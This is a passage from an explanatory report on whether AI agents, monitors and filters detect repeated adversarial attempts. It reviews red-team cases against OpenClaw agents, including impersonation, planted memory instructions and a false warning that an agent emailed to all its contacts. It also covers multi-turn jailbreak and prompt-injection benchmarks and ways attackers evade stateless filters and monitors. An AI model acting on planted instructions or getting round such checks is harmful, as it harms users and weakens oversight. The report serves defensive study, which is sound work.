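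Warnings between agents can also be false. In an earlier episode, Natalie pressed Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password, and Ash disabled its own mail program while trying to do so. After Ash wrote about this on Moltbook, a social network for agents, an agent outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing Natalie's password, although she had asked for the deletion herself. In case 11, which case 16 inspired, Natalie posed as Chris and gave Ash a fabricated warning about a named person. Ash emailed the warning to its whole contact list. If an agent acts on any warning it receives, a single false one can lead it to harm an innocent person, so it needs some way to check who sent the warning and what evidence supports it.

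### Circular verification

Doug and Mira had trouble with that kind of check in case 15, on the same day as their exchange about Natalie. A researcher, Gabriele, emailed both agents from his own address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents identified the email as social engineering (manipulating people, or here agents, into giving access or information) and refused to comply. They compared notes on Discord, and one praised their "good redundancy".

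Shapira and colleagues are less impressed. To find out whether someone had taken over Andy's Discord account, the agents asked that account. Andy replied that he was still their creator, and they accepted this as proof. But an impostor in control of the account would have sent much the same reply. Let $C$ stand for the possibility that the account was compromised and $r$ for the reassuring reply. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the reply:

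$$\frac{P(C \mid r)}{P(\text{not } C \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid C)}{P(r \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

If the reply is about equally likely in either case, the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The second agent's agreement added little evidence because that agent relied on the same Discord account.

The criticism is sound, but it applies more to the agents' confidence than to their decision. An unexpected email from an unknown address is a bad reason to stop obeying one's owner, and an agent can reject it without determining who controls the Discord account. Rejecting it would do harm in the rarer case where the email was true. Gabriele offered photographs and answers to personal questions as further proof, and the agents rejected both because he controlled them. Someone who had really lost his accounts would have had no way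 to regain access. Each new offer of proof also looks like another attempt at deception, so an agent that grows more suspicious with each attempt would trust the real owner less the more he tried to identify himself.

Shapira and colleagues note that such agents often cannot reach a trusted third party outside those platforms. A human employee could have phoned Andy, which would have provided much better evidence.

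### Memory as a detector

An agent's memory files could serve as the state of a stateful defence. In a conventional design, separate software applies the update rule $U$, and the person making requests cannot choose what it records. In these agents, the language model determines what to write, and the person under suspicion can talk to the model and so may influence what it records.

In one episode, Alex persuaded Ash to remove his name and details from its files, so a note about his conduct could have disappeared with them. The impostor in case 8 had the files deleted and replaced. The Bau Lab dashboard includes two complete versions of MEMORY.md from that session, written ten minutes apart, and in the second Ash still had the name the attacker had given it, "Amber". In case 10, new instructions arrived through the link in Ash's memory. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated test of OpenClaw-style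 agents, also found that saved memory can spread planted instructions and that these can be highly effective once an agent relies on them.

A record of refusals would be safer in a log that the agent can add to but cannot edit. OpenClaw's daily logs are append-only by convention, but these agents could change any file in their workspace, and Ash removed names from its logs when Alex asked. The virtual machines could have kept a copy elsewhere. Something would still have to read the log at the right moment, and the log would contain private information about everyone the agent had dealt with, including the majority who had done nothing wrong.

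In case 5, Doug and Mira each kept a file on Natalie, but only because she had asked them to remember all their conversations with her. Each file grew with every exchange. Detection across sessions requires this kind of record, but Shapira and colleagues did not test whether the files made the agents any better at noticing what she was doing. They measured the files' size, because the request was meant to use up the owner's storage.

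### Single episodes

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not estimate how often they happen. They left many attempts undocumented, especially unsuccessful ones, so readers cannot calculate how common responses like Doug's warning or Ash's lapse were. Such omissions can matter a lot. In case 10, the February 2026 paper reported that Ash readily complied with the planted instructions, and only the revised account includes the refusals, which made up about half of all the responses.

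Missed patterns are probably even less well recorded. When an agent writes that two requests are connected, the message is in the log. When it misses the connection but refuses both requests anyway, nobody has much reason to write it up. The study also has no comparison group of harmless people who repeated their requests, so readers cannot calculate recall or a false-positive rate from it.

Differences between the agents' results are hard to attribute to their models, because the researchers, tasks and forms of pressure also differed. Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, did well in cases 15 and 16, while Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, did badly in cases 7, 8 and 10. But Ash never received the requests that Doug caught, and Mira missed the pattern despite running on the same model as Doug. The software also changed partway through the study, as scheduled tasks often failed until an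 upgrade on 10 February.

A later paper, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), reports attack success rates for OpenClaw and five related systems. These rates do not show whether an agent noticed that an attempt was part of a series. The paper concludes that both the models and the software around them prioritize fulfilling the request and do not adequately account for an instruction's place in a chain of attack, which fits Mira's account of its own mistake. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most research on these systems examines particular attacks or isolated components and leaves risks across the agent's whole life underexplored.

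A direct test of memory would be fairly simple. Researchers could have the same account make a request that an agent refuses, return in a new session with a variation, and repeat this many times with the memory files switched on and off. The test would also need to include honest users who ask twice. Comparing the two conditions would show how much the files help an agent recognise someone it has already refused, and how many honest users they cause it to mistake for attackers.

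## Repeated attempts within one conversation

If the man in the shop example sends all twenty requests in one conversation, both the agent and a monitor can read the whole series. It is less clear whether either uses it well, partly because the history that exposes an attacker can also help him.

### How earlier turns help and hurt

Earlier turns are evidence of intent, but some are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose again that 50 of the shop's 10,000 weekly conversations are probing. If 90% of those contain a repeated request for an address, and 5% of honest conversations do too, a repeated request raises the chance of probing from 0.5% to only about 8%. A change of identity is stronger evidence. If 40% of probing customers claim to be first the woman's brother and then a courier, and 0.1% of honest customers do the same, the chance rises to about 67%. The percentages are invented,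 but they show why an agent should check whether a customer's story changes as well as count the requests.

Earlier turns can make a model less likely to refuse because its own replies serve as examples for later ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, describe this as a feedback process in which each reply influences the next. They observed that an explicit refusal can make later refusals more likely, while partial compliance can lead to more compliance. If the shop's agent has already confirmed the woman's street to help with a delivery, giving the house number too may seem like a small addition.

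A long history also weakens the effect of instructions. The shop's rule about customer data may be one line at the top of a context window that now holds thousands of words about parcels. The request may also be spread across several messages, and many safety mechanisms work best when a single message states the harmful aim openly.

### The same request after a refusal

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how earlier refusals and acceptances affect a model's response to the same request. They used questions from a computer-security forum. Three experts had labelled 50 of these ambiguous, meaning that either an honest specialist or an attacker might ask them. Eight models received each question in three ways: alone, after an invented history in which the assistant had twice refused it, and after one in which the assistant had twice agreed to help.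 The models complied with the ambiguous questions in 75.3% of cases when they came alone, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances. The refusals hardly affected compliance with clearly harmless questions, which the models still answered in 397 of 400 cases.

The user had asked the same question twice before in both histories, so repetition alone cannot explain the gap between 57.8% and 81.0%. The gap came from the assistant's invented replies, which differed between the histories. A model could produce this pattern by staying consistent with the replies attributed to it, without drawing any conclusion about the user. It might also treat asking again after a refusal as more suspicious than asking again after an answer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The invented refusals were also identical to each other, as were the repeated questions, whereas someone who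 is probing usually changes the wording.

Another part of the study gives a better sign that models use the history as evidence. In this part, the user and model worked through a security task in stages before the user asked for another version. Across 75 questions, compliance was 74.2% when the models received the question alone and 57.2% when it followed the earlier conversation. Yang and colleagues found references to that conversation in 57 of the 105 replies that changed from compliance to refusal, but in only 14 of the 298 that still complied. A model that cites the earlier turns when it refuses has probably taken them into account, though its stated reason may not be the real one. Compliance with harmless questions also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200, so the extra caution affected honest users too.

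A model's suspicion that it is being tested is different from recognition of repeated attempts, because a single artificial-looking scenario can raise that suspicion even if the user has made no earlier attempts.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports a larger effect of refusal. Attacks succeeded in 54.7% of its five-turn conversations overall, but in only 6.64% of those where the model's first reply was a refusal. The paper attributes the difference to the refusal staying in context. That may explain part of it, but the refusals were not randomly assigned. Models probably refused the most obviously harmful openings, and attacks in those conversations would have been less likely to succeed anyway.

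Models' own refusals have less consistent effects than invented ones. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, borrowed a technique from social psychology in which someone asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less. Each of 60 items paired a large request for an insulting ranking of every institution of some kind with a smaller request for one critical opinion about the same kind of institution. Jordan sent nine models the smaller request under three conditions: by itself, after the model had refused the large request, and after it had answered a harmless factual question. The table gives compliance with the smaller request for four of the models.

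| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless exchange | After a refused larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Opus 5 became far more willing to grant the smaller request after refusing the larger one, as people often do, and so did three other Claude models, to varying degrees. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less willing, but the harmless exchange lowered their compliance at least as much, so the drop doesn't show that they spotted the tactic. Jordan also tested the effect of a refused request on an unrelated subject. All nine models were more willing to grant the smaller request after refusing a related request than after refusing an unrelated one, whereas a model that detects repeated attempts should be less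 willing. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a refused larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic.

These were mild requests for an opinion, and an honest user who has asked for too much often does ask for less, so greater willingness after a refusal is not necessarily a mistake. When Jordan used requests from public safety tests, most of which asked for something usable such as instructions or code, Opus 5's compliance instead fell by 13.3 percentage points after a refusal. An earlier refusal can therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on the model and the request.

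Neither experiment sends a model a long series of reworded versions of the same request. A fuller test would send the same final request after zero, one, five and nineteen refused attempts, and after harmless conversations of matching length. It would also include honest users who rephrase a question because the model misunderstood them. If refusals of the final request rose with the number of refused attempts but not with the length of harmless conversation, and honest users still got answers, that would be good evidence that the model recognizes repeated probing.

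### When the user keeps pushing

A model that has refused several times may still comply. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), one model spent five turns trying to persuade another to write essays against established facts, such as a denial of climate change. The models refused to write these essays when asked directly, but over the five turns Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at least one in 51% of its conversations, Qwen3.5 in 24% and Grok 4.20 in 11%. In one transcript, the persuading model pointed out that the other had refused four times, so the other model had explicit evidence of the repeated attempts.

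The models' resistance depended heavily on the subject. They wrote a creationist essay in 53 of 90 conversations but denied the Holocaust in only one of 90. In several conversations, Opus 4.7 wrote the climate essay but kept a note calling it one-sided, even though the persuading model asked three or four times for a version without it. Opus 4.7 could evidently keep refusing to remove the note while agreeing to write the essay itself.

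Nogueira and colleagues did not compare these conversations with five separate requests, each in a new conversation. Five turns give an attacker five chances, so some of the successes may have come from the extra attempts rather than from built-up pressure. *ADVERSA* (2026) weakly supports this possibility. Four of its 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round, before the model had any earlier attempt to recognise.

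Larger multi-turn benchmarks have the same difficulty. *MultiBreak* (2026) contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims. Song, Liu and colleagues generated the scripts with language models and mostly kept those that worked against several test models. They ran the scripts against five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A newer set made in the same way succeeded against GPT-5 in 32% of cases when one automated judge assessed the replies and 55% when another did.

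Song and colleagues conclude that more turns expose more weaknesses. Their main comparison is not entirely fair, because they had selected the longer scripts for success and used a different program to write the single messages. A smaller test with 50 new aims avoids that selection. It compares the original single requests with longer scripts written for the same aims, and gives these attack success rates:

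| Turns | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2–6 | 16.8% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| 7–10 | 17.8% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Multi-turn scripts did better on all three models, but adding even more turns brought no consistent gain. Part of the improvement may come from rewriting, since a program trained to write attacks produced the longer versions. The results in the table suggest that spreading a request over a conversation helps the attacker somewhat, but they provide little evidence that a model's resistance steadily weakens.

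*MultiBreak* also measures how the success rate changes when an attacker reruns a script. Against Llama 3.1 8B, success rose from 68.2% in one trial to 91.3% within five and 93.8% within ten, according to the judge that agreed best with human readers on that model. The formula used earlier for repeated phone calls overestimates this gain, predicting 99.7% within five trials. It assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but some scripts probably work almost every time and others almost never.

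Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, examined how much such results depend on the number of attempts. They ran five published attack methods against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful requests. Under the methods' original conditions, with up to 50 exchanges, success against GPT-5 ranged from 24% to 81%. With a limit of ten exchanges and a requirement that three judges agree on each success, it ranged from 8% to 25%. In a wider test of 21 models, the success rate of the strongest method they assembled ranged from 18% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99% against a small Mistral model.

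Their comparison of varied and repeated strategies bears more directly on detection. One program used a different strategy from a prepared pool for each run. Another used the same strategy every time, with random variation in the wording, so each run took a somewhat different course. Over 15 runs, the single strategy reached high success within the first few, while the pool improved more gradually to about the same level. An attacker may therefore have little need to change strategies between attempts.

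Similarity between runs ought to help a defender who can compare them. Zhang and colleagues measured how alike the messages were using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. On a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, messages from different runs at the same turn averaged about 0.78 against Llama 3 70B and 0.81 against GPT-4o. The averages were nearly the same whether the attacker used a pool of strategies or a single one. Varying the strategy therefore did little to make the messages less alike, although the study's figures don't show how similar honest messages on the same subjects would be. The model under attack couldn't compare runs, because each one was a new conversation.

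### Monitors that read the conversation so far

A monitor can look for the pattern without having to answer the user. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) sets out the task in a form that fits many such systems. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ be the messages so far, including the assistant's replies, and let $y = 1$ mean that the conversation is a jailbreak. After each turn the monitor estimates a risk score and flags the conversation if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

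$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) \ge \tau$$

In the shop, the courier's message becomes one piece of evidence alongside the brother's story and both refusals.

According to the same paper, some datasets set $y$ to mark a conversation as a jailbreak if the user attempted one, and others only if the attempt succeeded. Under the second definition, a conversation with nineteen refused requests for an address is labeled safe. A monitor trained on such data would learn to ignore the failed attempts that should lead it to flag the twentieth.

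Checking after every turn takes more compute than checking once at the end. If the monitor rereads the whole conversation each time and the turns are of equal length, twenty checks require it to read 210 turns of text instead of 20, unless it can reuse earlier computation. Repeated checks also raise the chance of flagging an honest conversation. With a 1% false-positive rate per check, twenty independent checks would flag about 18% of honest conversations. The real figure should be lower because the checks share most of their text, but the single-check rate still understates how many honest conversations the monitor will flag.

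Some designs rely on the model itself to detect repeated attempts. *TRACE* (2026) includes a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that tells the model to review the full history before each reply and consider, among other things, whether the user has reframed a refused request. The prompt also warns against refusing merely because a topic is sensitive. This approach takes few resources and correctly directs the model to compare the current request with earlier refused ones, but the model has to notice the manipulation while being subjected to it.

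*THRD* (2026) uses one component to judge whether earlier turns form a progression towards harm and another to assess each reply after the user has received it. If the reply gave away too much, the second component raises the risk score for the next turn. The system can therefore react to partial compliance instead of treating it as a precedent for further compliance. However, the score rises only after a partial leak has reached the user, which is reasonable when the harmful task needs several pieces of information but less so when the secret is a single address.

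Monitors have achieved good results on some tasks. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports high recall and very low false-positive rates for a monitor that follows a user building a hateful picture story from panels that may each look innocent. But results can depend heavily on the attacker, as two tests of a defence called NBF show. NBF tracks how a dialogue develops and tries to block unsafe turns. In Song and colleagues' test, it cut attack success from 71% to 19% on GPT-4.1 mini and from 62% to 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it cut attack success only from 84% to 81% on GPT-4o and from 89% to 84% on Llama 3 70B.

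The two tests used different models and judges, which may explain part of the contrast. The main cause is more likely that Song and colleagues wrote every conversation in advance, while the attacks in *MT-JailBench* responded to the model's replies and could retry. People who probe a model behave more like the attackers in *MT-JailBench*, so detection rates from fixed scripts are probably close to the best a monitor will do. Most published tests of this sort of defence use scripts because they are much easier to collect.

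### Ending the conversation or prolonging it

When a monitor flags a conversation, the simplest response is to close it. The monitor in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* blocks the current request and ends the session. This has the same weakness as Claude's ability to close conversations, because the user can open another.

Closing the conversation gives the model no information about the user, and it may even help some attackers. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the eight models complied with 57.8% of ambiguous questions when the conversation history contained two refusals and 75.3% when there was no history. Closing a conversation after two refusals moves the user from the first condition to the second. With some models, closure would instead make compliance less likely. Opus 5, for example, was more likely to give an opinion after refusing a larger request than when asked directly.

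A limit that persists across conversations would be more useful. *MT-JailBench* gives some idea of its value, because its restricted setting allowed ten exchanges in total and no restarts. Under that restriction, the attack method that relied most on repetition saw its success rate against GPT-5 fall from 81% to 46%, while the method that relied least on repetition was unaffected. To enforce such a limit, a provider has to recognise returning users.

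In *CoopGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose the opposite response, keeping the attacker talking. They argue that a plain refusal gives the attacker useful feedback and lets them retry quickly and easily. Their system is designed for a sequence of messages in which each is a separate attempt and the tactics change, which is close to this report's definition of adversarial probing. One component gives vague answers, another offers decoys that look like progress to the attacker, and a third collects evidence. A coordinator chooses among them using a record of the system's earlier actions, which also keeps the decoys consistent with each other.

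*CoopGuard* adds up suspicion over the conversation with the formula

$$S(x_t) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k} F(x_k)\right)$$

where $F(x_k)$ is the suspicion raised by message $k$, $\lambda$ is a number below 1 that makes older messages count for less, and $\sigma$ keeps the result within fixed bounds. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the man's first five messages each score 0.3. The sum is then about 1.0, so five mildly odd requests weigh as much as one very suspicious message. The fading protects an honest customer who made one clumsy request early on. It also means that the system gradually forgets an attacker who spends a while on ordinary questions.

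The evidence for *CoopGuard* is weaker than its design. Li and colleagues report that it reduces attack success by 78.9% compared with existing defences, but the gain is much smaller against the best of those defences on each model. Attack success was 1.1% with *CoopGuard* and 3.0% with the best rival on GPT-5, 2.6% and 2.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 6.0% and 6.8% on DeepSeek-V3. The closest rivals only told the model to put safety first or reminded it to behave responsibly. The attacks came from the researchers' own set of 5,200 prompts. The main comparison also does not include a version of *CoopGuard* with its memory switched off, so it is unclear how much the memory contributes.

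Deception also makes false alarms more harmful. Li and colleagues tested the system on ordinary conversations and found that answers became somewhat less complete, but they did not measure what share of honest users received a decoy. A real courier with a torn label can call his depot if the agent refuses to help, but he may drive to the wrong house if it gives him a plausible false answer.

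## Filters that judge each request alone

The shop could put a filter in front of its agent to block any message that seems to be after a customer's address. Such a filter is a stateless defence that judges one request at a time, sometimes together with the reply. If it misses one probing message in a hundred, it stops nearly everyone who tries once. It does much less against the man in the example, who can keep rewording his request until one gets through.

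### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for repeated phone calls applies here too. If each attempt independently gets through with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds 63% of the time. If $p$ is 5%, ten attempts give the attacker a 40% chance. When the attacker's chance of success over $k$ attempts is small, it is close to $kp$. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 attempts, a filter working alone could miss only about one attempt in a million. Testers would need millions of attempts to measure a rate that low.

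Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter that always gives the same text the same verdict will block a message the hundredth time as surely as the first, so only changed messages count as new chances. Some targets also never yield. Suppose a tester attacks 100 scenarios, and a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average. If every scenario has the same 1% chance, about 63 of them will have fallen after 100 attempts each. If ten scenarios have a 10% chance and the other ninety are unbreakable, the average for one attempt is still 1%, but the count stops at ten. With $n$ scenarios and a separate probability $p_i$ for each, the expected share that falls within $k$ attempts is

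$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

This is never higher than the value the simple formula gives for the average $p$, so that value is an upper limit, provided the attacker doesn't get better with practice.

An attacker who learns from refusals can succeed more often than one whose chance stays the same. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each refusal, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 43% of the time, compared with just under 10% if each attempt's chance stays at 1%. Negev learned this way, rewording planted instructions using the reasons Ash gave for refusing them.

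### Published success rates

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection against its agents by number of attempts. Some of the tests come from Gray Swan, a security firm. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a late-2025 model, now mainly of historical interest. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The highest rates in that report were for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. For Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the single-attempt rates come from TechFeed, a Japanese news site, and the rates for repeated attempts come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last column shows what the simple formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

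| Model and test | Attempts | Success at first attempt | Success within all attempts | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.6, screen-operating agent, no added safeguards | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
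| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula is roughly accurate for ten or fifteen attempts but much too pessimistic for 100 or 200, as one would expect if some scenarios resist almost every attack. The 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 achieved about as much as eight independent attempts would have. With safeguards, the attack success rate after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

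The newer test stops at 15 attempts, within which the attacker's success rate is 2.0%. If the attacker doesn't learn, this implies a success rate of at most about 13% within 100 attempts. That is a large improvement on Opus 4.5, although the comparison is rough because the two tests differ.

The older test gave a stronger result at 100 attempts. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time at one attempt and still close to zero at 100, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. TechFeed says Anthropic retired this test because Claude models had nearly saturated it, leaving little difference between their scores. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection test. Anthropic's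 *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test included. It also reports that Opus 5.5, tested without production safeguards, refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, so resistance to planted instructions does not imply resistance to a malicious user.

OpenAI's figures are harder to use. VentureBeat reported that the system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) covers prompt injection in one section, with a score for resistance to known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. That kind of score doesn't show how an attacker who kept trying would fare.

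The percentage of attempts that succeed does not alone show how many environments an attacker can breach by trying repeatedly. For Opus 4.8 working in a web browser, VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, when the model was allowed to reason before acting. The test had 129 environments. If each received ten attempts, 0.5% would be about six successes. All six could be in one environment (0.8% of the total) or in six different ones (4.7%). The second case is worse for a defender because persistence works in more places. Opus 5 had no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2% of similar scenarios.

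### What each side remembers between attempts

The agents in the Gray Swan and browser tests presumably began every attempt with a fresh context, since an injection test normally restarts the user's task each time. If so, the rates show how a model handles many separate attempts, but not whether it would notice a series. The attackers may not have learned much between attempts either. Gray Swan's newer test uses a collection of 1,130 attacks, and *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) points out that most injection benchmarks replay the same attack text across runs. An attacker who studied each failure would probably succeed more often than the published curves show.

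In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to resist prompt injection, then attacked them with prewritten texts and with programs that revised their attempts after seeing the results. The prewritten texts almost never worked. The programs made about 250 attempts at each of 40 tasks and succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the tasks, depending on the model. This gap overstates the value of learning from earlier attempts, because the researchers had picked the 40 tasks for being vulnerable and a single prewritten attempt is a much weaker test than 250. Every attempt was a new run in which the agent started with only its instructions and the user's task, so it had no record of the earlier attempts, while the attacking program could use the results of up to 249 of them.

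### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the strongest filters that judge each interaction alone. They are separate language models that check the user's request and the main model's answer, and block the exchange if either looks dangerous. Anthropic generates their training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. Attackers routinely get past a model's own trained refusals but struggle to get past these filters.

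Anthropic tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions over seven days. Four participants got harmful answers to the eight target questions, but only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

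This is good evidence that the filter is hard to beat by hand, but it doesn't give a value of $p$ for the formula. Dividing one success by 300,000 interactions would treat the interactions as independent, even though a participant who finds a universal jailbreak has usually built it up over many failures. The test also ended after a week, and ordinary attackers have no such deadline.

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that an automated search had got past the classifiers after hundreds of thousands of queries, many of them flagged. They recommended monitoring queries in batches as well as one at a time.

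### Counting the flags

A stateless filter can respond to persistence only by becoming stricter. Anthropic did this with Opus 5.5, temporarily widening the safety margin of its cybersecurity filters while it works to lower their false-positive rate. A stricter filter reduces $p$, but it also blocks more harmless questions near the boundary, including those from people who ask only once.

Batch monitoring uses information that the stateless filter discards. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of honest requests, and a typical customer sends 100 requests in a month, for an average of half a flag. If flags on honest requests were independent, only about one customer in 6,000 would get five or more that month. An attacker whose attempts trigger the filter 90% of the time would have about 90 flags after 100 attempts. The monitor could act on the fifth flag without making the filter stricter for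 other customers, and it might well act before any attempt got through.

The assumption of independence is as doubtful for honest users as for attackers. A virologist's ordinary questions may resemble each other, so a filter that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next twenty. Her chance of reaching the limit would then be much higher than one in 6,000. A provider could respond to the flags by reviewing the account or asking what the work is for before it blocks anyone.

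Providers already do some of this counting. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they note that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban, which they give as an example of the monitoring they recommend. Their result therefore shows how the filter performs when nobody acts on the flags. An ordinary attacker using one account would probably have lost access long before succeeding. But a ban relies on flags counted per account, and an attacker can open several accounts. It also requires the filter to flag the attempts, and someone who asks the shop's agent for an address with a believable story may never trigger it. A monitor that compares the content of requests could help in both situations, but Sabolić and colleagues had to measure how much a filter gains from a record of earlier requests.

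Companies sometimes search their records after a reported jailbreak. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. The company was judging its own product, but the dispute over the outputs shows that a success rate also depends on what the judge counts as a success.

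### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

To compare requests, a monitor has to recognise when a new attempt is a variant of an old one. Red teams attack a system on its developer's behalf to find weaknesses, and developers increasingly automate this work. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a collection of thousands of successful attacks may consist largely of a few attacks reworded. This finding about how developers train agents suggests that recognising variants is harder than it sounds.

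In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had met. After training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, the larger collection gave less protection against the most effective attack, which succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

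With 40 test tasks, those percentages mean 19 failures against 11. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, and the larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons. However, the difference was only one or two tasks in every comparison except the first. The experiment supports the claim that more successful attacks do not necessarily lead to better protection, but it is weak evidence that the larger collection is worse.

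Once an attack program finds something that works, such as telling the agent that its user's task is already complete, it tends to reuse it on task after task, which is useful for detection. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety. RL-Hammer could be rewarded for low word overlap between attacks or for distance between their embeddings. Its developers found that it earned these rewards by changing capitalization and wording or adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same underlying strategy.

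He and colleagues therefore compared strategies instead of texts. For each successful attack, a language model wrote a short explanation of how the text diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. The researchers turned each explanation into an embedding $\mathbf{x}$ and looked for a small set of recurring strategies, stored as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{D}$, from which they could rebuild the explanations:

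$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{D}\boldsymbol{\gamma}$$

Most entries of $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ are zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. A language model then graded how fully those strategies accounted for a new attack, and the researchers rescaled the grade to run from 0 to 1. A reworded copy of a known attack should score near 1, and an attack with a new strategy near 0.

They used this score to check how well each growing collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. The score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. A new attack program, which the researchers rewarded for finding strategies missing from its collection, reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models. These scores fit the explanation, but they come from one set of unseen attacks and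 rely on a language model's judgement at two stages.

Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar pattern in a public competition that the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Of the 1,433 winning attacks it grouped, a meaningful share used the same persuasive move in unrelated settings. For example, a false claim of a manager's approval worked on an expenses agent, and an attack on an agent that orders industrial supplies used a very similar claim.

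A monitor that compares wording can therefore miss the connection between two attempts that share a strategy. Comparing embeddings of the whole text may not solve this, because details such as names and account numbers can dominate the comparison. In the shop, the man's request for the woman's address might be closer to an honest question about her parcel than to his next request, which is about a different woman. Zhang and colleagues found high similarity between separate runs of the same attack, but unlike an attacker who knows that a monitor compares embeddings, their attack programs had no incentive to make the runs look different.

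The repetition also helps the defender, who may need to recognise a few strategies instead of thousands of texts. A monitor could store a description of what each message is trying to achieve and compare these descriptions. He and colleagues built their method to train agents and didn't test it as a detector. Every text in their collections was a successful attack, so the study includes no false-positive rate for harmless messages. That rate could be high, because an accurate description of the man's message about the torn label would also fit a real courier's message.

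## Network scans and image classifiers: the first detectors that remembered

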